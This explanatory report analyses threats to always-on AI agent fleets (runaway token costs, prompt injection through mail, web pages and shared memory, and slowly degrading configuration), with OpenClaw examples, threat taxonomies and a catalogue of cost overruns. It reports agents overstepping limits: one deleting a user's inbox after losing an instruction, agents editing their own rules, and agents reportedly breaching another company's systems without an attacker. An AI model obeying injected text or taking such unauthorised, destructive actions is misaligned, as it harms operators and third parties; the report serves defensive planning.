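# Three threats to always-on AI agent fleets: runaway cost, injected instructions and degrading configuration

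## How an always-on agent fleet works

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, requests an action such as sending an email or running a program, receives the result, and continues from there. Some agents work only while a person is using them, but an always-on agent also starts when a timer fires or a message arrives, so it acts when nobody is watching. Several agents that share models, tools, credentials or data form a fleet. The operator is the person or organisation that configures the agents, pays for them and is responsible for what they do.

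The ordinary features of an agent fleet can harm its operator even if nobody breaks into a computer. The agents can run up costs by themselves, and outsiders can steer them through the email and web pages they read. The instructions, memory, skills and permissions that shape the agents' behaviour can also slowly get worse through many small changes that each looked harmless.

An imaginary trading company runs 20 agents. Each reads a mailbox and web pages, can spend company money on orders, and can edit its own memory. The company pays for all 20 through one account with a model provider. The agents run on OpenClaw, a real open-source framework that connects a language model of the user's choice to chat channels, tools, stored memory and a scheduler.

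### One turn of the loop

Suppose a supplier emails one of the agents to ask whether a delivery arrived. The email starts a turn, the stretch of work between a trigger and the agent's final answer. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles the context: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the operator's own instruction files, notes from memory, the earlier conversation and, at the end, the supplier's email. It then sends the context to the model, which returns either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, for instance a search of the warehouse records for an order number. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it and appends the result to the context. The harness then sends the whole context again, because the model retains nothing between calls. This repeats until the model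 returns an answer without a tool call or the harness stops the loop.

Answering the supplier's question may take four or five calls, and comparing prices across ten websites may take dozens. The loop has no built-in upper bound, so the harness or the provider has to set any limit on calls, time or money. The model receives the operator's rules and the supplier's mail as one sequence of text. Labels mark the source of each part, and they influence how the model treats it but don't guarantee that the model will follow the rules over the mail.

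### Tokens, prices and caching

Models read and write tokens, fragments of text that average about four characters in English. Providers usually charge one price for input tokens (everything the harness sends) and a higher one for output tokens (everything the model generates). Agents still tend to spend most on input, because the harness resends the context with every call. If the context holds *C* tokens at the first call and grows by *g* tokens at each later one, a turn of *n* calls sends *nC* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. With 20,000 tokens at the start and growth of 2,000 per call, a 30-call turn sends 1.47 million input tokens. A 60-call turn sends 4.74 million, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the cost. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the 30-call turn costs $2.94 for input and, if the model writes 300 tokens per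 call, 9 cents for output.

Prompt caching lowers that bill. The provider stores its intermediate computations for text it has already processed, and charges less when the next call opens with the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 78,000 tokens cost full price only the first time they are sent, and the input bill for the 30 calls falls from $2.94 to about 43 cents. This estimate excludes the fee some providers charge for storing the text.

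The discount depends on an exact match from the first token onward. If a line near the top of the context changes, the provider has to process everything after it again. Providers also discard stored text after a while, sometimes within minutes, so an agent that wakes twice an hour may pay the full price for its first call each time. Harness design therefore affects the bill in ways that operators will not easily notice. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes include a change to stabilise prompt caching across separate scheduled runs. According to *Which File Does What?* by the AI company Nous Research, its Hermes Agent harness copies the agent's memory into the context once, at the start of a session, and leaves that copy unchanged even when the agent saves something new to disk. This keeps the opening text identical, but the session runs on slightly old memory.

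### The context window and compaction

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and an agent that runs for days will reach it. The usual remedy is compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how the harness summarizes older parts of the conversation when the limit approaches, saves the summary in the session's transcript and keeps recent messages intact. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, offers several variants, including a summary written by a model and compaction services run by OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's *Compaction* also gives cost as a reason to compact, since a shorter context is cheaper to resend.

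The model that writes a compaction summary selects which details to leave out. If the operator typed "ask me before you pay anyone new" into the chat on Monday, that instruction survives compaction on Wednesday only if the summary includes it or the agent has saved it to a file. OpenClaw tries to reduce the loss by prompting the agent just before compaction to save important information to its memory files. This helps to the extent that the model identifies what will matter later. A rule in an instruction file is safer because the harness reloads the file.

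### What starts an agent when nobody is watching

The simplest trigger is the heartbeat, a timer that starts a turn at fixed intervals so the agent can check whether anything needs attention. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory, describes how OpenClaw's heartbeat worked in February 2026. Every 30 minutes, OpenClaw started a turn with a prompt to follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw silently dropped.

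OpenClaw's developers have since rebuilt the heartbeat as an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check", described in *Heartbeat migration*. It still runs every 30 minutes by default in the agent's main conversation, but setup creates it for only one agent, and operators have to add it for any others. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. The checklist is now in a private note attached to the job, and the agent can rewrite that note during a run. Checks that find nothing to report still leave no message in the chat, but the operator pays for them.

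The cost of these runs depends mainly on how much history each one carries. OpenClaw's documentation from spring 2026 put a heartbeat at roughly 100,000 tokens with the full conversation and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. These are round figures from a page of configuration advice, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude. If the trading company gives all 20 agents a half-hourly check, it pays for 960 runs a day. With full history and one model call per run, that is 96 million input tokens, or $192 a day at the invented price before any caching. With fresh sessions, it is about $4 to $10 a day.

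Scheduled jobs, often called cron jobs after the Unix scheduler, start a turn at set times, for example to prepare a briefing at seven every morning. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a scheduler that stores the jobs, wakes the agent and can either deliver the output to a chat channel or another web service or leave it undelivered. Events can start turns too. In releases since August 2026, a job can wait for a stream of events or for a condition, which OpenClaw checks as often as every 30 seconds. New mail in a Gmail inbox or a request from another program can also start a turn. For ordinary mailboxes, OpenClaw ships a watcher that passes new mail to a restricted reader agent. The watcher is off by default and requires a list of approved senders, presumably because an open mailbox lets any stranger choose when a turn starts and supply part of its text.

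The same release added a limit that switches off a recurring job after ten consecutive execution failures. One successful run resets the count. The limit doesn't stop a job that runs without error but accomplishes nothing.

Other harnesses work similarly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has scheduled tasks that run in the cloud even when the user's computer is off, and activity on the code-hosting site GitHub can start them. Hermes Agent also has heartbeats. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a standing instruction to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed, so that an idle agent does not create busywork.

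Early always-on agents had limited autonomy. Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and that the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after an explicit order to act alone. During the study, they upgraded to a version that fixed some of the bugs, but they still saw no self-directed planning without instructions. That was in February 2026, and both the models and the scheduler have changed considerably since.

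### Files that the agent can rewrite

An OpenClaw agent gets its character and rules from plain text files in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the current layout as follows.

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, rules and priorities, how to use memory, notes on local tools |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and active projects |
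| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term memory: durable facts, decisions, short summaries |
| memory/ | One log file per day |
| skills/ | Instructions for particular kinds of task; these override skills of the same name from elsewhere |

None of this is program code, so changing a sentence in AGENTS.md changes the agent without a build or release step. In the version that Shapira and colleagues ran, agents could modify all of these files, including their own operating instructions. This is how an agent adapts to its user through conversation, but it also lets a mistake in one turn become an instruction for all later ones.

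Some lines in these files may not reach the model. By default, OpenClaw limits each file to 20,000 characters and the whole set to 60,000 (roughly 15,000 tokens), with a separate limit of 4,000 for USER.md, and cuts the excess. As the files grow, a rule in the part that is cut stops having any effect, although the operator can still read it on disk. Sources also differ on how the files are loaded. Shapira and colleagues describe OpenClaw inserting the main instruction files on every turn. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Bau Lab's website about its own agents, the harness inserts AGENTS.md automatically, and the agent opens SOUL.md and its memory on its first action because AGENTS.md tells it to. If that is right for a given version, the boundaries in SOUL.md depend on an instruction in AGENTS.md, which the agent can also edit.

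### From one agent to twenty

An agent can increase its own workload by starting sub-agents. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* defines a sub-agent as a background run that an existing run starts in a separate session. Each sub-agent therefore has its own context and adds its own tokens to the bill. The parent run receives an identifier immediately and continues working, and the sub-agent reports to the original chat when it finishes. OpenClaw warns against checking on sub-agents in a loop while they run. If a model does the checking, each check requires another model call.

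Agents also come to share credentials. The trading company pays for all 20 agents through one account, and if it also uses a single access key, the provider cannot show how much each agent spent. If that key reaches a limit, all 20 agents stop at once.

OpenClaw gives each agent its own workspace directory, so memory is separate by default, but operators have good reasons to connect agents. The trading company, for example, keeps a shared folder of supplier notes that every agent reads and can change. Nobody has to teach the same fact 20 times, but a false note can also spread to every agent.

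Agents also write to each other. Shapira and colleagues put four of their agents on one server of the chat service Discord and two on another, together with the agents' owners. A message from another agent enters the context the same way a supplier's mail does. The harness may add the sender's name, but the receiving model has no independent way to check whether the sender wrote the message on the operator's behalf or is passing on something from a web page.

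### What the operator stands to lose

Security engineers organise risks of this kind in a threat model, which lists the assets worth protecting, the sources of harm, the paths by which harm reaches an asset, and the controls that block a path or limit the damage. A source of harm can be a mistake as well as an attacker. For example, a fraudster who sends a false invoice could reduce the trading company's bank balance, as could a schedule that someone set to every minute instead of every hour, and a spending limit is a control against both.

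Money is the most visible asset of a fleet operator. It includes the bill for tokens and whatever the agents buy.

Delegated authority is the power to act in the operator's name, together with the data that power reaches, such as mailboxes, the payment account and customer files. It can extend further than the operator intended. OpenClaw stores credentials outside the workspace, but only one directory up in the default installation. The workspace is the agent's starting folder and doesn't restrict access, so the agent's tools can reach other files on the machine unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which confines the tools to a restricted area. Scheduled jobs can run when nobody is present, which raises the question of whose permission they run on. For some jobs, OpenClaw records which tools the job could use when it was created, limits the job to those tools, and excludes any that need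 a person present to approve them.

The third asset is reliable behaviour. The company needs its agents to handle an invoice next month as well as they do today. This is difficult when a task has many steps, even if nothing changes. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, on a system that gets 95% of individual steps right but becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, such a workflow succeeds 36% of the time; at 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A successful trial is also limited evidence of reliability. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described an OpenClaw workflow that had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction to ask before acting and deleted everything.

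## The three threat classes and what they leave out

Money, delegated authority and reliable behaviour are each usually harmed first by a different threat. Cost runaway is spending that is no longer useful but keeps growing through the agents' own operation. External injection is text or code from an outsider that an agent takes in while working and follows as an instruction. Configuration degradation is a gradual loss of quality or safety through many small changes to the configuration or what it depends on. The configuration is everything outside the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that shapes an agent's behaviour: instruction files, memory, skills, tool definitions, permissions, schedules, and the choice of model and harness version.

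These definitions exclude some cases that look similar. If the trading company's agents spend $500 in a day comparing suppliers before a large order, the company may consider the high bill worthwhile. Spending another $500 to repeat the comparison after the order has gone out is cost runaway. An agent that reads a hostile email and only reports the odd request in it has not suffered an injection. An agent that believes a supplier's false delivery date has not suffered one either, because the supplier deceived it without giving it instructions. If an employee deletes half of AGENTS.md and every agent fails the next morning, that is an ordinary fault with one traceable cause, not degrading configuration.

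| | Cost runaway | External injection | Configuration degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cause lies | The agents' own loops, schedules and sub-agents | Content or code from outside | Accumulated edits by people and agents, and suppliers' updates |
| Does it need an adversary? | No | Almost always, though an agent can also mistake an innocent text for an order | No |
| How fast harm builds | Minutes to days | Seconds after the agent acts, or much later if the text first settles in memory | Weeks to months |
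| Asset hit first | Money | Delegated authority | Reliable behaviour |
| What the operator sees first | A usage alert, a bill, or agents that stop at a limit | Often nothing, then an action nobody requested | More corrections and slightly worse work |

The speeds are rough expectations for a fleet like the trading company's. A threat in any class can also lead to one in another. For example, an injected instruction can start an expensive loop.

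### How published taxonomies divide the risks

The three-way division is a working tool for operators, not an established standard. Most published taxonomies start from attacks. The best-known are two lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. One covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and the other covers agents.

The current LLM list appeared in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight in the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents carried the other 25%. Prompt injection, the usual name for most of what this report calls external injection, kept first place although the data contained few cases. OWASP attributes the small number to teams' efforts to block such attacks. That may be right, but the data would look the same if successful attacks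 were simply rare.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "unbounded consumption" sixth, up four places. SC Media's *OWASP warns of 'unbounded consumption' risks in AI models* described the 2025 version of this entry in terms of attackers who overload a model with queries and leave its owner with the bill, although the cost runaway that the name suggests can happen without an attacker.

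*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) lists ten risks: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. OWASP's project leads move a risk to this list once the model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten. No entry is specifically about an agent's own spending or about slow decline without an attacker.

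Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate scheme in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, which reviews 66 studies and sorts the threats into 32 families. They label each family by the part of the agent it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it breaks and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it. For readability, they also arrange the families in three groups: functional threats, interaction threats, and "systemic and operational" threats to infrastructure, suppliers and oversight. The systemic group includes resource exhaustion, but as something attackers do. Their account of behavioural drift likewise begins with compromised information that an agent repeatedly retrieves. The taxonomy therefore includes threats similar to runaway cost and degrading configuration, but attributes them to an adversary.

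Baek and colleagues do not sort threats into exclusive "internal" and "external" categories, because one attack can cross several boundaries. A malicious document may come from the web, alter the agent's reasoning, stay in its memory and trigger an unauthorised action later. Their labels can describe that whole path, while someone using the three-way division can only classify the attack as external injection and note that it also damaged the configuration.

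*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) divides threats into internal and external, and adds a third group for threats to the logs and audit tools that record what agents did. The internal group includes deliberate violations by agents or staff as well as misconfiguration, hallucination and poor oversight. An operator would find that group too broad to act on, because it would include an endless loop, a stale memory file and a dishonest employee, and a spending cap helps only with the loop. The third group still fills a gap, since an operator who looks for degradation in the logs needs those logs to be complete.

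The published threat class closest to cost runaway is "cascading or runaway action", one of ten in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a threat model for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The class includes a repair loop that repeatedly restarts a service and a task that branches until it exhausts a budget. The paper also includes "benign failure", in which model error or a feedback loop does harm without an adversary. But its memory class concerns injected content, so gradual decline from ordinary edits has no class of its own.

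Governments have grouped the risks of agentic AI by features of the system. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

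The three-way division gives far more room than any of these to harm that needs no attacker. Each class also requires different work from the operator: limiting what agents spend, limiting what outside content can make them do, and tracking what has changed. But the division is less detailed, so a security engineer who needs to know whether an attack came through a tool description or a message from another agent will get more from OWASP or from Baek and colleagues.

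### Why a fleet is not just many single agents

Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per day. No agents fail on 37% of days, and five or more fail on the same day less than once in nine months. Now suppose instead that the agents fail only because of something they all share, such as a model update or a software package, which has a 1% chance of failing each day. Then no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 100 fail on the remaining day. The long-run average is still one failure a day, but spare agents can no longer replace the failed ones because they fail at the same time.

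Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat this formally. They borrow from the theory of bank risk and write the harm from agent *k* as

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ

Here *J* is a shock common to the whole fleet, which equals *M* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. The factor *a*ₖ is the agent's exposure to that shock, and *ξ*ₖ is the agent's own independent shock, with average *μ*. The risk measure is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1 − *τ* of cases. With *τ* = 0.95, these are the worst 5% of days.

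As the fleet grows, the independent terms average out to *μ*, but the common shock remains because it is the same for every agent. If the average exposure is 1 and *p* is no larger than 1 − *τ*, the expected shortfall per agent approaches *Mp*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*, compared with an ordinary average of *Mp* + *μ*. This limit does not depend on the number of agents, so adding more cannot lower it.

Of the 100 agents, an average of 3.4 fail on the worst 5% of days if failures are independent. If the failure is shared, the average is 20, because all 100 fail on one in five of those days. With 10,000 agents, the independent average falls from 3.4% of the fleet to about 1.2%, while the shared average stays at 20%. The theorem follows fairly directly from its assumption that one shock hits every agent, and operators cannot use it to estimate how likely such a shock is. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters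 illustrative and their paper preliminary. The useful result is that redundancy does not protect against a fault in something the agents share.

Shared dependencies do fail in this way. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM was available for three hours on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Help Net Security reported nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM to connect to language models. If all of a fleet's agents installed updates automatically, the backdoor could have reached all of them at once. Fixing versions and updating a few agents first would have given the fleet a chance to avoid most of the exposure.

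Faults can also spread from one agent to the next. Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet as a random network in which each agent has *c* links on average and each link passes on a compromise with probability *q*. The size of an outbreak depends on the product *β* = *cq*. An outbreak stays confined to a few agents if *β* is below 1, but above 1 it can reach a share *S* of the fleet, where *S* = 1 − *e*^(−*βS*). If every agent exchanges notes with four others and accepts half of the false notes, *β* is 2 and an outbreak can reach about 80% of the fleet. If agents accept only one false note in five, *β* is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups caps an outbreak that starts in one agent at 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who reaches all four groups can still compromise about 80%. These results are for very large networks, so they are a rough guide at best for 20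 agents.

Agents that respond to each other make a common shock worse. In the same model, if each agent takes on half of the average harm among its peers, the fleet's total harm doubles. Constant imitation only amplifies an existing shared shock. But Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad, the fleet acquires a common risk even when its members share no model or software.

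### Harms outside the three classes

A single bad update that stops a whole fleet fits poorly under degrading configuration, because degradation by definition takes many small changes. Other harms fit none of the three classes.

The most obvious omission is a single destructive mistake. For example, someone asks an agent to tidy up old records, and it deletes the current customer file. No outsider wrote the instruction, the run cost a few cents, and the configuration was the same as the day before. The incident in which Summer Yue's agent emptied her inbox after losing one instruction is closer to this than to gradual decline. Rare mistakes are a practical concern in a fleet because its agents run so often. If one run in 100,000 ends in a destructive error, the trading company's 960 scheduled checks a day would produce one about every 104 days.

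The three classes also leave out malicious insiders. An employee who writes a false bank account into the shared supplier folder fits neither injected instructions, which come from outsiders, nor degrading configuration, which happens gradually. Podala Narasimha lists a related case, in which a user who is allowed to make requests of the agent tries to use it to get something the user's own account does not allow. His remedy is to make the agent act with the requester's permissions instead of its own broader ones.

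A compromised model provider could do more damage than either. The provider processes every context the harness sends, and its model chooses every tool call, so an attacker who controlled it would not need to hide instructions in an email. If all the agents use one provider, its compromise would also be a common shock. Podala Narasimha places the provider outside the operator's trust boundary but leaves attacks on the model's training out of his analysis.

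Finally, agents can exceed the scope of their task without being attacked. Cross (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, with no human attacker involved.

### The argument over a fourth class

An operator could add a class for unauthorised action, meaning consequential acts that neither the operator nor an outsider told the agent to carry out. It would cover both destructive mistakes and agents that go beyond their task. OWASP's lists give some support for this. Its 2026 LLM edition moved "excessive agency", the risk of giving a system too much power to act alone, to third place, and Help Net Security reports that both the votes and the incident data supported the move. The agent list includes rogue agents, but TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent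 Risk List* summarises these as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. That description does not cover an agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake.

The better reason for a fourth class is that controls built narrowly for the other three can miss these harms. A spending cap will not stop a deletion that costs little, a filter on incoming mail has no malicious message to block, and a comparison with last month's configuration finds no difference. In a related result, Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection cannot change how often irreversible harm happens in their model, because it comes after the act. The risk falls only if the agents are less able to carry out the act or a smaller share of the fleet is exposed to the common shock. This conclusion depends on the assumption about timing, since an approval step before the deletion could still prevent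 it.

On the other hand, the controls for a fourth class largely exist already. Podala Narasimha designs his defences assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent's choice of tools and inputs. One of his rules rejects any request by an agent to scale a service down to zero, which would shut the service off. The rule works equally well against a hijacked agent and a confused one, because it checks only the request, not the reason for it. Access control and procurement dealt with insiders and suppliers long before there were agents. A class defined by the absence of an attacker would also be hard to apply after an incident, because the operator may not know whether the agent misread its task or obeyed a hidden instruction.

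That defence of three classes depends on how the operator uses them. A company whose agents read only its own files might conclude that injection is no concern and leave their permissions unrestricted, and then nothing would keep a mistaken agent out of the customer file. Three classes are enough for an operator who restricts every agent on the assumption that it may someday act wrongly for any reason, but an operator who restricts only the agents that read outside content needs the fourth.

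## How agents run up costs without an attacker

An agent can run up a large bill even when the model, the harness and every tool work as designed. It only has to keep going after its work has stopped being useful. Each extra step costs money, and in a long conversation each step costs more than the one before.

### Why long loops cost more than proportionally

The harness resends the whole context with every call, so *n* steps send *nC* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens, where *C* is the number of tokens in the starting context and *g* is the number each step adds. The first term is proportional to the number of steps. The second counts the tokens added by earlier steps, which come to zero at the first step, *g* at the second, 2*g* at the third and so on. This term increases roughly with the square of the number of steps and makes up more than half of the total once *n* exceeds 1 + 2*C*/*g*.

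Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per step and writes 500 tokens of output per step. The last column assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that storing them adds no charge.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
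|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 million | $1.26 | $0.35 |
| 50 | 3.45 million | $14.30 | $2.30 |
| 100 | 11.9 million | $48.60 | $6.54 |
| 200 | 43.8 million | $177.20 | $21.02 |

Without caching, the first step costs 9 cents, the hundredth 88 cents and the two-hundredth $1.68. Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps raises the bill from about $49 to about $177, more than three and a half times as much.

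Caching makes the loop much cheaper, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps because the harness resends everything at each step. With a 90% discount, the agent can run only about three times as long for the same money, reaching $49 after about 320 steps. The operator also loses the discount whenever a tool takes longer to respond than the provider stores the text. If that happened at every step, the operator would pay the uncached price.

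The context window accidentally limits how much a loop can cost. The agent in the table would fill a one-million-token window after 491 steps, having spent about $1,000 without caching, and the loop would have to end. Compaction lowers the cost of long tasks that eventually finish, but it also removes this limit. Suppose the harness compacts the context from 200,000 tokens to 30,000 each time it fills up. The average step then costs about 47 cents however long the agent runs, so an agent that takes two steps a minute and never finishes spends about $1,350 a day, not counting the cost of the summaries.

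Limits on individual requests do not catch this growth. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 list in which a turn costs about a tenth of a cent at the start of a session and about 50 cents by turn 100. If the cost per turn rises steadily, those 100 turns cost about $25. Each request stays within its limit, but OWASP warns that many such sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars.

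### What an idle fleet costs, and when a bill is a runaway

The trading company's 20 agents each run 48 heartbeats a day. If each heartbeat sends 20,000 tokens in a single call, the fleet uses 19.2 million input tokens and costs about $77 a day, or $28,000 a year, before it does any work. Caching may not help much, because the provider may discard the stored text in the half hour between checks. The actual bill would be higher, since a check that finds something leads to more calls.

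Whether the $77 is wasted depends on what the checks are for. An agent that looks for a cancelled delivery 48 times a day may find nothing for a month and then save the company a $10,000 order. The company is paying to learn of a cancellation quickly. If the checks continue after the supplier has closed, the $77 is runaway spending.

A bill can also rise because the company has more work. If token costs and completed orders both double, the cost per order is unchanged and the increase is not a runaway cost. If costs double while orders stay level, the operator has reason to investigate, but the agents may have taken on harder cases or the provider may have raised its prices.

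The size of the bill is a poor guide to whether an agent's spending is out of control. A 200-step run that costs $177 and correctly reconciles a year of accounts may be worth the money. An agent that repeats the same failed search 20 times costs about $3, but it is already a small runaway and will become a large one if nothing stops it. A better test is whether another step could plausibly change the result. This is easy to judge for a search that keeps failing in the same way, but hard for an agent exploring an unfamiliar problem, where 50 fruitless steps may come before a useful one. An operator who stops every run that shows no progress will also stop some that would have reached a useful step.

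### How spending gets out of control

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of cost overruns from the public issue trackers of agent frameworks. Several of these reports show how ordinary operation can lead to runaway costs.

Runaway costs often start with a failed tool call. The harness appends the error to the context, and the model tries again. Retrying is sensible if a server was briefly overloaded, but if the cause is a damaged record, every attempt will fail for the same reason. The model may also vary each attempt slightly, so a check for identical calls would miss the loop. Retries multiply when several layers of software perform them. If a tool contacts a service three times before reporting an error, the harness runs the tool up to three times per request, and the model requests it three times, the service can receive 27 requests for one piece of work.

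Sub-agents multiply costs in a similar way when the harness lets them start sub-agents of their own. If each agent starts three others, four levels of delegation below the original agent produce 121 agents in total. At ten steps each, with the token counts in the table, they cost about $152. A fifth level brings the total to 364 agents and $459. Delegation can also save money, because each sub-agent starts with a short context. Ten sub-agents taking ten steps each cost $12.60, about a quarter of the cost of one agent taking 100 steps. The savings disappear if the sub-agents repeat one another's work or keep delegating. Parallel agents can also overspend a shared allowance if several check the balance and spend the same money before any of them has recorded its spending.

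Context can grow much faster than 2,000 tokens per step. In one of Khan's cases, a single image, encoded as a long string of characters, exceeded the context limit 31 times over. In another, a model that monitored an agent's work received up to 2 million tokens in one call. At $4 per million tokens, a call of that size costs $8. Cutting long tool results would prevent some of this, but it can remove information the agent needs. A maintainer of the framework smolagents said the developers had decided against it because it "would introduce silent errors".

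Compaction can become a loop. If the fixed instructions and the new summary take up most of the window, or the agent reopens the same large files after every summary, the context soon fills up again. The harness then compacts it again, and the operator pays for the reading and summarizing while the task makes no progress. Khan includes two reports of compaction loops in Claude Code. In one, a user spent $235 in four days, and Anthropic fixed the bug within two days of the report. The other cites at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025.

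Forgotten scheduled jobs are harder to find because nothing fails. Someone at the trading company asks an agent to check a price every five minutes until a purchase goes through, completes the purchase by phone and never cancels the job. At 20,000 tokens per check, the job costs $23 a day, or about $8,400 a year.

Automatic top-ups remove another accidental limit on spending. An agent running on prepaid credit stops when the balance reaches zero, but some providers offer to charge the customer's card whenever the balance falls below a set amount. Operators of always-on agents have good reason to use this, because an empty account would stop the whole fleet overnight. But with top-ups of $50, a loop that spends $1,350 a day triggers 27 charges, each of which looks like an ordinary payment.

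An agent with cloud credentials can spend far more than its token bill. It may need only a few cents' worth of tokens to request a large server, which then costs money every hour, even while the agent is idle. A token limit does not count those charges, and stopping the agent does not switch off the server. The operator may also see the charges too late. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that practitioners warn cloud billing runs about a day behind agents' spending.

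### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan, an independent researcher, started with open-source agent projects on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars. A project qualified if it had a setting for budgets, costs or token limits, or if the title of an issue in its tracker mentioned a cost overrun. Khan then searched the issue trackers of 21 projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". A language model filtered the search results for one part of the collection before a person classified them, while a person searched directly for another part.

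Khan kept 110 of 167 candidate entries, each of which included a stated loss or multiplied token count, a specific mechanism, or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, in which users reported reproducible overruns. The other 47 are 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases. One of the 110 concerns OpenClaw.

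Khan sorts the entries into eight groups by mechanism. The counts below cover all 110 entries, including feature requests and acknowledged gaps as well as incidents.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 |
| No built-in budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
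| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

Poor visibility and missing budget controls let a loop continue but do not start one, so the groups mix causes of spending with reasons nobody stopped the spending. An agent that retries endlessly in a framework without a budget control could reasonably go into either group.

A second person classified the entries independently to test whether the categories were clear. Khan measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and one when they always agree. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then

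*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

The raters agreed on the type of case in 89.4% of 113 classifications, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.837. They agreed less on the mechanism, where kappa was only 0.44. They identified poor cost visibility (0.78) and media costs (0.65) fairly consistently, but the other categories overlapped. Retry loops may well be the most common mechanism in the collection, but the exact count of 27 is not very reliable.

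The strong result for case type also supports the count of 63 confirmed incidents less directly than it seems to, because Khan derived that count from a separate grouping that the second rater did not score. For case type, the raters chose among four labels: a bug that the framework had fixed, an unfixed bug, a feature request, and a maintainer's statement about the problem. Khan also warns that the line between incidents and feature requests is the weakest part of the scheme. A user who asks how to control costs may be requesting a feature or reporting that the agent has just overspent.

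None of these figures measures how common runaways are. Khan selected projects partly because they already had reports of overruns, then searched those projects for more. The catalogue has no count of runs that ended normally, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It also omits closed commercial products and incidents that companies recorded only internally. The number of entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but agent frameworks and their users also multiplied in those years, and Khan does not treat the rise as evidence that the problem is getting worse.

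To reduce the selection problem, Khan studied 20 other projects, chosen by popularity under the search term "LLM agent" with no cost-related filter. Khan examined 186 of their 3,461 issues in detail and found 63 that qualified, spread over 12 projects. The main catalogue also has 63, by coincidence. This is good evidence that cost overruns recur in independently developed software, but it doesn't give an incident rate, and only one person classified these reports.

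Khan also found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. That is almost inevitable in a collection of failures, because users rarely report a limit that worked. The reported losses are also modest, and the largest, about $2,150 for a single user, accounts for most of the total.

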